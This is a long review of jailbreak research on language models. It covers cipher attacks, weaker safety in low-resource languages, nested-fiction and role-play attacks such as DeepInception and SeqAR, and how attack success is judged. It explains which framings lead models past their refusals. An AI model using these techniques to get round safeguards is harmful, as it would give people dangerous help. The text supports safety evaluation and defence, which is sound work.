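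Models could also do better on later tests because their developers had trained them on the test questions. Xu's team ran two extra experiments to check this for HarmBench, the source of their questions, and concluded that such training could not fully explain the newer models' gains. Developers may also have trained models on CipherChat itself. Its code has been public since 2023, and a developer could easily use it to generate refusals in Caesar cipher or Morse code. This would lower the measured rates without necessarily teaching a model to refuse in other codes.

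More recently, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models at the Qatar Computing Research Institute in *aiXamine*. They scored resistance to jailbreaks from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer models. Each score is the average of three tests, one of which comes from CipherChat. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 98.5, so it must have scored at least about 95 on the cipher test. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B averaged 99.5, so it must have scored at least about 98. Models with middling averages, such as Gemini 3 Flash (70.3) and GPT-4o (51.4), could have done well or badly on ciphers.

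The researchers left the companies' moderation filters on, so the scores reflect the models as customers use them, and a high score may be partly due to the filters. Many of the commercial models, including GPT-5 mini, were the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and the largest models of 2026 may behave differently.

The Qatar results also bear on the claim about stronger models, although they mix ciphers with other jailbreaks. Alibaba's smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 54.5 and those with at least four billion parameters scored close to 99, so the larger models were safer. Meta's models showed the opposite pattern, with scores falling from 67.6 for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to 47.8 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Larger models were therefore not consistently safer or less safe, which agrees with the contrast between GPT-4 and Claude 2 in 2023.

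Models' ability to read codes has kept growing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested three Claude models on science questions written in cipher. Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. This qualifies the 2025 finding that models read only familiar codes, or at least suggests that models can read more codes as they improve. A code that is harmless because one model cannot understand it may therefore need attention in the next model.

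Yuan and colleagues recommended that developers include encoded text in safety training. As with the retrained filters at CUHK, this risks making models refuse harmless requests, such as a student's request for help with a Caesar cipher puzzle. Deniz and colleagues found a moderate tendency for models that resisted jailbreaks better to refuse more harmless requests in ordinary language. Their over-refusal tests use plain text, so they would not detect a model that refused harmless requests only when they were encoded. The 100 harmless tasks that Yuan's team put into cipher in 2023 would detect this.

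## Safety across languages

Safety training can fail on requests in Bengali through mismatched generalisation, as it does with ciphers, even though people who write to a chatbot in Bengali are usually just using their own language. English made up about 93% of GPT-3's pretraining text and 90% of Llama 2's, according to *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023). Bengali made up less than 0.01% of GPT-3's. Pretraining uses so much text that a model can learn to converse in a language from a tiny share of it. Safety training uses far less text, most of it in English, so what a model learns about refusing requests may carry over only partly to other languages.

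*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of user. One asks a question in their own language and gets a harmful answer without trying to bypass the model's safeguards. The other deliberately chooses a language in which the model is weak, and may add a jailbreak prompt found online. The first user is often the one at risk. In one example, when a user asked how to hide self-harm, ChatGPT responded safely in English and Chinese but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

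### XSafety

XSafety, which Wang's team built at CUHK and Tencent, covers 14 safety issues with 200 test items each, in ten languages. Seven issues are types of harmful content, such as insults, crimes and breaches of privacy. Six are kinds of instruction that may cause a model to respond unsafely, such as a request to play a role. The last issue is common sense about physical danger. The languages are English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German. The team chose them because they have many speakers and models at the time could hold a conversation in them.

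The team avoided the best-known English collections, from OpenAI and Anthropic, because developers might already have trained their models on them. Instead, it took 13 of the 14 issues from a Chinese dataset, *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023), leaving out that dataset's "Sensitive Topics" scenario. The common-sense items came from an English dataset.

A benchmark written for Chinese chatbots may reflect Chinese concerns, so the team manually removed items tied to China, such as a question about how to reduce crime in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou by improving the "quality" of migrants. They translated the remaining items into each language with Google Translate, and professional translators proofread the results twice, changing 15.5% of items in the first round and 3.4% in the second. The translators could also rewrite an item if it did not represent harm in the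 culture of the new language.

These steps deal with obvious local references, but they cannot add questions about harms that the Chinese dataset never covered. For example, a question about caste would appear in Hindi only if a translator happened to adapt an item that way. Because the questions are rewritten, a difference in results between two languages may also come partly from the questions themselves.

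Wang and colleagues tested four models. The table shows the percentage of answers that were unsafe.

| Model | English | Average of other languages | Safest other language | Least safe language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.0% | 15.9% | Chinese, 8.1% | Bengali, 37.4% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 10.3% | 18.7% | Russian, 14.1% | Japanese, 29.9% |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 14.6% | 23.6% | French, 16.8% | Hindi, 36.5% |
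| Vicuna (open model) | 6.0% | 33.4% | French, 9.4% | Bengali, 81.6% |

Llama 2's average leaves out Arabic and Bengali, which the model did not support. Every model was less safe in every other language than in English. Wang and colleagues link this to the amount of pretraining text in each language, but the two do not match closely. GPT-3's data contained about 18 times as much French as Chinese, yet ChatGPT gave unsafe answers more often in French (13.7%) than in Chinese. GPT-3's data is only a rough guide, because OpenAI has not published the language mix for ChatGPT.

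ChatGPT also judged the answers, after Google Translate had translated them into English. To check its judgments, two people labelled 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2 in eight languages. They found 2.3% of ChatGPT's English answers unsafe, and an average of 8.5% in the other seven languages. ChatGPT's own judgments gave 2.0% and 10.4%, which overstated the gap between English and the other languages by about a third. For Llama 2, the two people found slightly more unsafe answers than ChatGPT did in every language. The eight languages did not include Bengali, where the gap between ChatGPT's answers and its English ones was widest.

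### Asking plainly and attacking on purpose

Deng's team came from Alibaba's research arm in Singapore and several other institutions, and one author, Sinno Jialin Pan, is at CUHK. Their benchmark, MultiJail, contains 315 harmful English prompts, most from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages. The team grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. Each low-resource language makes up less than 0.1% of the archive, and each high-resource language makes up more than 1%.

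The team gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the prompts unchanged to represent ordinary users, then added a popular English jailbreak prompt to represent attackers. The table shows the rates of unsafe responses.

| Language group | ChatGPT, plain | GPT-4, plain | ChatGPT, attack | GPT-4, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% | 81.90% | 40.21% |
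| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% | 81.48% | 37.14% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% | 79.37% | 44.76% |
| Average of the nine other languages | 10.19% | 5.96% | 80.92% | 40.71% |

Given plain requests, models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, this gap depends heavily on Bengali, where 28.25% of answers were unsafe. Its rates in Swahili (7.94%) and Javanese (8.57%) were close to its rate in Vietnamese (7.94%), a high-resource language.

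In the deliberate case, the jailbreak prompt had a larger effect than the language. It raised ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses in English from under 1% to 72%, and switching language added only about nine percentage points. GPT-4 was less affected by the prompt, and switching language added about twelve points. The amount of text available in each language made little difference when the jailbreak prompt was used.

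Deng's team also tried translating the jailbreak prompt itself. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. The researchers think ChatGPT no longer fully understood the prompt. Attackers do not need to know the language, since machine translations of the plain requests drew slightly more unsafe answers than native speakers' translations (11.15% against 10.19%). Without a jailbreak prompt, an attacker who put each request to ChatGPT in all nine languages would have received at least one harmful answer to 44.76% of the requests.

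### Repairing the gap

Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. Across three safety issues and four languages, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. It fell from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian, but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese. The test did not include Bengali, where ChatGPT had given the most unsafe answers. Still, the improvement suggests that ChatGPT had learnt to refuse these requests and could sometimes do so in other languages when it worked through English.

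Deng's team retrained the model instead, using a method called Self-Defence. The model expands a few seed examples into a larger English set, translates the set into other languages and is then trained on the result. For ChatGPT, the team used 50 English examples, 30% of them about harmful requests and the rest ordinary, plus nine translations of each. Afterwards, the average unsafe rate fell from 10.19% to 3.95% for plain requests and from 80.92% to 60.00% under attack.

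The training also made ChatGPT less useful, as measured by its average accuracy on two multilingual tests of reasoning and common sense. Accuracy was 46.7% after training on ordinary examples alone, 41.4% with the 30% mix and 35.3% when every example was about a harmful request. The researchers suggest that the safety examples contained too little detail, since most were just a refusal with a brief reason.

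The safety examples may also explain less of the gain against attacks than it seems. In a smaller sample, the version of ChatGPT trained only on ordinary examples gave safe answers to 37% of attacks, compared with 34% for the version trained on the 30% mix. A clear improvement appeared only when safety examples made up 70% or more of the data.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Tongji University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses reasoning in English during training. The method starts with two copies of the same model. The "teacher" copy gets a harmful question in, for example, Bengali, along with the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The "student" gets only the Bengali. Training moves the student's word-by-word predictions towards the teacher's, with more weight on words where the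 teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs. These are often the words of a refusal. The method doesn't require anyone to write example answers in Bengali.

Qin's team trained on XSafety's questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested on MultiJail, which the team considers harder. On an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the failure rate across ten languages fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed (from 48.17% to 48.16%), so the loss of usefulness that Deng's team saw is not inevitable. However, the method needs a model that already refuses reliably in English, and Qin's team tried it only on models with seven or eight billion parameters.

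### Newer models

In a small later test using XSafety, Claude 3 gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time in English and 15.5% to 18.5% in Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. The gap was narrower for Google's Gemini, which gave unsafe answers 8.6% of the time in English and 13.5% to 15.3% in the other three languages.

By 2025, the safety gap between English and other languages had almost closed on some large models for plain requests. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports tests using HarmBench questions in ten languages. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 4.0% in English and 8.0% in Bengali, its worst language. Claude Sonnet 4's was 6.0% in English and no higher in any other language. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model still had a wide gap, with unsafe rates of 11.5% in English, 44.5% in Bengali and 47.5% in Telugu.

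The large models again showed a safety gap between languages when they were attacked. One attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 15% of requests in English and 82% in Bengali. The same attack never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in English, but it worked on 45% of requests in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. A different attack succeeded against GPT-4o about equally often in English and Bengali, so the effect of language depends on the attack.

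*The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks in English and Chinese on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. The researchers used 32 forbidden questions, repeated each test 25 times, and had people review the 38,400 answers. Attacks succeeded consistently more often in Chinese. GPT-4o was the most resistant model and Qwen-Max the least. The study did not test low-resource languages.

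### Refusing less or understanding less

An unsafe answer in Bengali may mean that the model did not learn to refuse in Bengali, or that it did not properly understand the request. In the first case its answers should be fluent but harmful, and in the second they should be muddled or irrelevant. MultiJail allows a rough check because its judge counted invalid answers separately. With plain requests in Bengali, 28.3% of ChatGPT's answers were unsafe and 8.3% were invalid, so it usually understood well enough to give a harmful answer. Only 1.3% of Llama 2's answers were unsafe, but 40.6% were invalid, so much of its apparent safety came from failing to give a sensible answer.

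Weak command of a language can also make a model look less safe than it is. XSafety's hardest safety issue was common sense, which it tests with multiple-choice questions. One asks the model to pick the unsafe way of keeping warm, antifreeze or a blanket. A wrong answer probably means that the model misread the question or lacked the knowledge, and has little to do with refusal. Qin's team counts invalid answers as failures along with harmful ones. After the team's training, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed on 63.8% of Swahili prompts, but only 6.7% of its answers were unsafe and 57.1% were invalid. The team found this pattern only for Qwen models in Swahili, and in other cases most failures were unsafe answers.

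However, poor Chinese is unlikely to explain the higher jailbreak success rates in Chinese, because Alibaba and DeepSeek build their models for Chinese users. Weak safety training seems to explain most of the gap on large models in widely used languages, while poor understanding of the language matters more for small models in languages such as Swahili. As with ciphers, weak safety training can also go unnoticed until a model understands the language well enough to answer harmful requests.

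Automatic judges also make errors that vary by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of two open models in ten languages by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies. The automatic judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Its most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Farsi, where answers often explain first and decline later, it missed refusals that did not come at the start. A more capable judge is not always more accurate. When Wang's team used Claude 3 as a judge, it labelled 85.1% of ChatGPT's answers unsafe, while people had labelled 7.7% unsafe.

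### Cantonese

Neither XSafety nor MultiJail includes Cantonese, the everyday language of Hong Kong. Researchers have mostly tested how well models understand Cantonese. *How Well Do LLMs Handle Cantonese?* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from CUHK and the University of Hong Kong, tests factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. *HKCanto-Eval* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds tests of local culture. Safety tests in Cantonese have become more pressing now that the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI) has built a model for Cantonese speakers.

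Canada's AI safety institute ran the Cantonese part of the joint test that Vij and colleagues describe. A native speaker heavily edited machine translations into Hong Kong Cantonese because the software kept lapsing into Mandarin. The test's 148 prompts covered private and sensitive information and intellectual property, but not violent crime or jailbreaks. The two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, gave unacceptable answers about as often in Cantonese as in English.

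This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models rarely replied in Cantonese. One answered entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. The other used Mandarin for 43% of its answers and a mix of Cantonese and Mandarin for 42%. The result therefore shows that the models could handle Cantonese questions, but not whether they would be safe in a conversation held in Cantonese. The judge also had trouble with regional context. The translations used Hong Kong Cantonese, but the evaluation followed Canadian law, so some prompts no longer served their purpose because they asked for help copying works already out of copyright in Canada.

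PKU-Alignment's *Beaver-zh-hk* deals with local context more directly. It has 2,508 test items in 29 categories, and 15 of the categories are written around Hong Kong's politics, laws and society. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports a 100% attack success rate on GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model with prompts in Shanghainese and Cantonese. The attack also used cultural framing and an automated search for effective strategies, so the figure does not measure the effect of Cantonese alone.

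## Fictional and nested scenarios

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request will sometimes comply when the request is part of a story. For example, it might decline to explain how to open a particular kind of lock, but describe the method in some detail when writing a burglary scene for a crime novel. This works in plain English, without the codes or unfamiliar languages that safety training doesn't cover. The model seems to treat the request as a fiction-writing task, in which a character may know how to open locks.

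Novelists and screenwriters have good reasons to ask for scenes that involve harmful acts, so developers cannot simply train models to refuse them. The harm depends on whether the scene contains instructions that would work outside the story. A nested scenario puts stories inside the story, and in tests models have complied more with nested scenarios than with simpler fictional requests.

### DeepInception

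The best-known demonstration is *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The three joint first authors and Bo Han were at HKBU, and the other two authors were at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of Sydney. The team later added newer models and presented the paper at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024.

The attack uses only the chat interface, and the same fictional frame can be used for any request. The researchers removed repeated requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, and tested the attack on the rest. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers reported the average as a percentage of 5. The table compares these scores with those on a second benchmark, Jailbench, and with attack success rates from a separate test by Yang and colleagues.

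| Model | Harmfulness, AdvBench | Harmfulness, Jailbench | Success rate in Yang's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 71.2% | – | – |
| Falcon | 69.6% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 22.2% | 28% to 30% |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 22.8% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | 42.8% | – | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 22.6% | 18% |

The team also tested the attack's components. Plain requests scored lowest, even with a fictional setting added. Requests with layers of story scored higher, and the full nested version scored highest. Adding layers generally raised scores up to a point, but with too many the model sometimes drifted from the original request. The settings that worked also varied by model, and the researchers guess that this depends on each model's pretraining text.

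### A scale that starts at 20%

The judge gives a refusal a score of 1 out of 5, so a model that refuses every request scores 20%. This is why so many entries in the paper are exactly 20.0%. PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request to get it past another, scored 20.0% on both Llama 2 and GPT-4, so it failed completely. A few entries for follow-up requests are below 20%, and some are zero. These values are impossible on this scale, so they must be errors or come from another calculation.

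The headline scores therefore overstate how far the models complied. GPT-4's 41.6% is an average of 2.08 out of 5, and because a refusal scores 1, that is only about 27% of the way from refusal to full compliance. The average could mean that GPT-4 complied fully with about a quarter of the requests and refused the rest, or that it gave vague answers to most of them. The judge's instructions reserve a score of 2 for warnings and general information.

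On Jailbench, DeepInception scored between 21.6% and 22.8% on all five models, including two versions of Llama 3, so the models refused almost everything. PAP, a persuasion-based attack, beat it on all five with scores of 28.8% to 32.2%, although the paper says that DeepInception and an automated extension of it drew the most harmful content on this benchmark. The extension, in which a second model asks follow-up questions, beat PAP on four of the five models. On AdvBench, CipherChat from CUHK-Shenzhen also beat DeepInception on all three OpenAI models, scoring 81.6% on GPT-3.5.

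Because scores start at 20%, they also obscure some real differences. DeepInception's lead over PAIR on GPT-4 is larger than it looks, because PAIR scored the minimum. Self-reminders cut the score to 21.6% on GPT-4 and 20.0% on Llama 2, near or at complete refusal, although the paper says they generally fail to protect models.

DeepInception's figures have also changed between versions of the paper. *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quoted them as 36.4% on Llama 2, 23.2% on GPT-3.5 and 11.2% on GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is impossible on the current scale, so the first version must have measured something else.

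The judge may also have overrated how harmful the answers were. Li and colleagues ran the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard, automatic filters that rated between 88.5% and 100% of them safe. Even among the answers that the judge rated most harmful, the filters rated at least 90% safe. The researchers conclude that the attack gets past filters, but some of the stories may have contained little that a reader could use.

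In two of the paper's examples, the model complied, but its answer probably would not have helped anyone. When the team asked OpenAI's o1 how to cut down a stop sign, the plan involved a robotic arm with a "nanotechnology-enhanced blade". When they asked GPT-4o to locate a building in a photograph, the characters in its story agreed on the coordinates usually given for San Francisco as a whole.

Yang's team used a stricter judge. In their comparison, a GPT-4 judge wrongly counted 28.0% of failed attacks as successes, while their own classifier did so for 9.6%. Their Llama 2 also had Meta's safety instructions in its system prompt, which may explain the attack's 0% success rate on that model. Even under the stricter judge, the attack drew harmful and relevant answers from GPT-4 on nine of the 50 requests (18%).

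### The comparison with Milgram

Li and colleagues explain the attack through the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this. According to Li and colleagues, 65% were willing to give shocks that could have been dangerous. In the analogy, the attacker is the experimenter, the model is the volunteer, and the content of the story is the person receiving the shocks. The researchers argue that the model enters a state of "self-loss", in which it follows instructions without considering the danger.

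The rival explanation is that the model's training to follow instructions competes with its safety training, and the model complies because a story request looks like an ordinary writing task. The table lists what the analogy predicts and whether the rival explanation predicts the same.

| Prediction of the Milgram analogy | Evidence in the paper | Does the rival explanation predict it? |
|---|---|---|
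| The model obeys more when the person asking has authority | None, since the team never varied authority | No, any user's instructions would do |
| Leading the model on in steps works better than asking directly | Three follow-up questions raised GPT-4's score from 24% to 53% | Yes, each step is another instruction to follow |
| The model stays obedient afterwards | Mixed, since later direct requests scored above 20% but usually below the attack itself | Partly, since the model may copy its earlier answers in the same conversation |
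| The model obeys although it takes the harm to be real | None | No, the model complies because it treats the harm as fiction |

The evidence that models keep complying after the attack is weaker than the paper claims. After the nested story, the researchers sent new harmful requests without a story. They write that these requests drew more harmful content than the initial attack, but that was true only of Falcon. With five new requests, the harmfulness score fell from 41.6% to 28.3% on GPT-4 and from 42.8% to 28.6% on Llama 2. Still, a fully recovered model would have scored about 20%, so the attack had some lasting effect.

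Another experiment measured the probability Llama 2 assigned to a fixed piece of harmful text after different kinds of prompt. The probability was higher after a nested story than after a persuasion attack or a plain request. This supports the paper's claim that the story prepares the model to produce harmful content, but it does not test the role of authority, since both explanations predict the same result.

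The last row of the table is the biggest problem for the analogy. Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting a real person, which is why the experiment is disturbing. In an appendix, Li and colleagues suggest that when a crime becomes part of a story, the model may treat it as a "fictional plot" rather than a crime, and may lack the ability to judge the consequences. This is close to the rival explanation and hard to reconcile with an account based on obedience to authority.

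A direct test would keep the story the same and vary only who appears to be asking, such as a teacher, a police officer or an anonymous user. If the answers stayed the same, the analogy's main claim would not hold. So far, the paper shows that nested fiction weakens refusals, and the simpler explanation accounts for that without assuming that the model defers to authority as a volunteer might.

### Distraction and invented characters

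Xiao and colleagues tested another possible cause, that a crowded prompt distracts the model. Earlier research had found that models reason less well about mathematics problems that contain irrelevant details. Xiao and colleagues asked whether irrelevant material could also make a model less likely to notice a harmful request. Guanhua Chen was at SUSTech, and the other three authors were at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics.

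The team placed each harmful request inside a complicated, unrelated task and excluded role-play, to separate the effect of distraction from that of playing a character. One model wrote the surrounding text, and a classifier scored the target's answers so that the first model could improve its next attempt. The best surrounding text succeeded on 66.7% of the 50 requests against the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and on 38.0% against GPT-4. The rate on Llama 2 was 70.0%, but 28.7% when the system prompt included Meta's safety instructions.

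Xiao and colleagues ran the attack without the distraction, and then without the part that turns the model's attention back to the request, to see which part mattered. The starting rates were lower in these runs because they used a different attacker model that had no examples to copy.

| Version | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 34% | 34% |
| Without the distraction | 2% | 34% |
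| Without the return to the request | 36% | 8% |

Distraction was essential on Llama 2 and made no difference on GPT-3.5. The reverse was true of the instruction to return to the request. The researchers conclude that an attack needs both parts to work across models, but the results suggest that the two models failed for different reasons. GPT-3.5's failure looks more like competing objectives, because it depended on an instruction about what to do next. Each result comes from a single run on 50 requests, but the gaps are too large to be chance.

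SeqAR, by Yang and colleagues, including Hongru Wang, who was at CUHK, returned to role-play. One model invents characters for the target model to play, and the attack uses several of them in the same prompt. It succeeded on 50% of requests against GPT-4o, 40% against a small Llama 3 and 78% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the same tests, DeepInception succeeded on 10%, 6% and 6%.

A comparison on Llama 2 supports the idea of distraction. When the team gave each character its own prompt and counted a success if any prompt worked, the success rate was 36 percentage points lower than with all the characters together. The separate prompts gave the attack just as many chances, so combining the characters must have mattered. Changing the order of the characters lowered the rate by only about 10 points.

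Competing objectives mattered at least as much. SeqAR also gave the model two instructions about how to open its reply. Removing either one cut the success rate on Llama 2 from 92% to around 60%, and removing both cut it to 2%. The characters therefore rarely worked without instructions that the model was trained to obey. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found when they changed the wording they dictated for GPT-4's replies.

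Encoding SeqAR's prompts in Morse code raised its success rate on GPT-4 to 84% but lowered it to 2% or less on Llama 2 and both versions of GPT-3.5. The weaker models probably could not read the code, as in the CipherChat experiments. Morse code alone succeeded on only 4% of requests against GPT-4, so the fictional scenario accounted for most of the attack's success on that model.

The SeqAR team developed its prompts on 20 of the 50 test requests, which could have inflated the results. The attack success rate for Llama 2 was 100% on those 20 requests and 87% on the 30 unseen ones. For GPT-4 it was 60% on both sets. Both SUSTech teams told Meta and OpenAI about their attacks before publication and warned that the attacks might no longer work.

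### Newer models

*TeleAI-Safety*, a benchmark that China Telecom's AI institute and several universities published in December 2025, tested DeepInception on 14 models with 342 harmful requests. The table shows the results for seven of the models, next to the average for all attacks tested on each.

| Model | DeepInception | Average of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 3% | 21% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 14% | 28% |
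| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 27% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 40% | 38% |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 54% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 56% | 50% |

Fictional framing had become a weak attack on OpenAI's strongest models, though GPT-5 was much more vulnerable to ciphers, at 61%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest model overall, but DeepInception was the second most successful of the 15 attacks on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise had strong general defences but was vulnerable to ciphers.

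These rates depend heavily on the judge. When the researchers had 19 automatic judges assess the open model Vicuna's answers to DeepInception, the success rate ranged from 2% to 96%. The average was 68%, the same rate they report for Vicuna in the main comparison, so the rates for the other models are probably averages too. Judges seem to disagree about whether a story with a harmful theme counts as a harmful answer. Because rates vary so much between judges, the difference between the 6% that Yang's team found for Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is not enough to conclude that Google's models got worse.

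*TeleAI-Safety* also found that some attacks triggered moderation on the commercial models, so the companies' filters, as well as safety training, may have contributed to the low rates.

Xu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 13 attacks included ReNeLLM, which is related to DeepInception, but not DeepInception itself. ReNeLLM rewords a request and places it inside another task, which can be a story or something else, such as writing code. It had the highest average success rate, at 66.6%. It succeeded on 79.5% of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% against o1-mini, the two most resistant models in the study, but on only 27.0% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and none against Qwen2.5-Max. Training models to recognise fiction would therefore leave them open to requests placed inside other kinds of task.

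ReNeLLM's results also varied more between attempts at the same question than those of any other attack. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against this kind of framing, because the next attempt may succeed with a slightly different frame.

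## How attacks are scored and how they entered standard test suites

Success rates for the same attack differ between papers partly because researchers count successes differently. If a model gives natural, relevant answers to 60 of 100 harmful requests, and 30 of those answers are harmful, a team could honestly report a success rate of 60% or 30%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
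| Harmful share of all requests | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| Harmful share of valid answers | 30 ÷ 60 | 50% |
| Average on a 1-to-5 scale, divided by five (harmful answers score 5, the rest 1) | (30 × 5 + 70 × 1) ÷ 100 ÷ 5 | 44% |
| Average share of a checklist completed (each harmful answer contains half the items) | 30 × 0.5 ÷ 100 | 15% |

Yuan and colleagues used the first measure to score cipher attacks, and the DeepInception team used the third for nested fiction. The choice of measure can change the conclusion about which model is safer. Suppose a newer model understands 90 of the requests and answers 45 of them harmfully. It is less safe than the old model by the first measure (45% against 30%) but equally safe by the second, because half of each model's valid answers are harmful. The first measure tracks how much harmful material an attacker gets, while the second tracks how well the model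 refuses requests it understands.

In his June 2026 survey at HKUST, Huang lists obstacles to evaluating jailbreaks, including ambiguity in success, datasets and metrics, and the difficulty of comparing experiments. The worked example shows ambiguity in the metric. Success is ambiguous because teams disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. *TeleAI-Safety* requires an answer to break the safety policy and address the request, so a rude but irrelevant reply does not count. CipherChat's judge checked whether a response was toxic, which suits insults better than instructions.

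Success rates can mislead when a dataset contains requests that models answer without any attack. The open model Mixtral failed to refuse about 40% of the requests in AdvBench, so a high success rate on that list may be weak evidence that an attack works. Even with the same list and metric, two teams may get different results if they use different versions of a model or allow a different number of attempts.

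Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier surveys, benchmarks and frameworks used success rate as their only measure of attacks. These included PyRIT and garak, two general tools for probing AI systems. The h4rm3l benchmark was one of the exceptions, since it also covered whether attacks transfer between models.

### Keyword lists, models and people

The simplest judge is a keyword list. One version checks for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Another checks for a willing opening such as "Sure". Both are fast, need little compute and are easy to reproduce. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak papers published since 2022 and found that most relied on keywords. Huang also wrote the 2026 survey, and his co-authors were at HKUST and Lingnan University in Hong Kong.

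The team collected answers from failed attacks that might look successful, then measured how often each judge labeled them as successes. The table shows these error rates for three kinds of failure.

| Judge | Agrees, then refuses | Only restates the request | Misunderstands the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords that signal refusal | 7.7% | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| Keywords that signal agreement | 84.6% | 33.7% | 65.8% |
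| HarmBench's judge | 30.8% | 63.6% | 22.2% |
| StrongREJECT's judge | 21.5% | 16.5% | 38.8% |
| PAIR's judge | 16.9% | 16.5% | 11.8% |
| GuidedBench's checklist | 5.6% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The two keyword lists count different kinds of failed answers as successful attacks. Checking for agreement phrases wrongly counts answers that open with "Sure" and then decline, and checking for the absence of refusal phrases wrongly counts answers that politely repeat the question. The exact rates are less certain than this pattern, because a language model picked out the failed answers and a few of them did contain some harmful information.

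Most newer papers use a language model to score attacks. For CipherChat, Yuan's team wrote a separate GPT-4 judging prompt for each domain. People agreed with 96.3% of GPT-4's judgments in the one domain where the team checked them.

Two experts on Huang's team labelled 700 answers and agreed on 93.4% of them. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one expert on 97.1% and with the other on 94.9%, more often than the experts agreed with each other. GPT-4o agreed with them less often, on 92.5% and 88.5%.

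The simple agreement rate can make a judge look better than it is when most answers fall into one class. If people consider 90 of 100 answers harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with them 90% of the time but misses every harmful answer. Xu's team therefore used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement among people was 0.84, while Meta's LlamaGuard filter and a judge made of several cooperating models both reached 0.80.

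The same team compared the attack success rate from each judge with the rate that people found. The gap was 0.34 percentage points for the group of models, 8.33 for LlamaGuard and 11.66 for a single model asked for a yes-or-no verdict. This measure can hide errors, because a judge that wrongly passes ten answers and wrongly fails ten others has a gap of zero. The group of models also had an F1 score of 0.99. Both missed harmful answers and false alarms lower this score, so the group's errors were rare. It used about 18 times as many tokens as LlamaGuard, which matters when checking tens of thousands of answers.

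Xu's team found that language models often made mistakes by relying on surface cues such as "sure" and by misjudging harmful content in fiction, such as a film. The second mistake may help explain why the 19 automatic judges in *TeleAI-Safety* disagreed so widely about DeepInception on the open model Vicuna.

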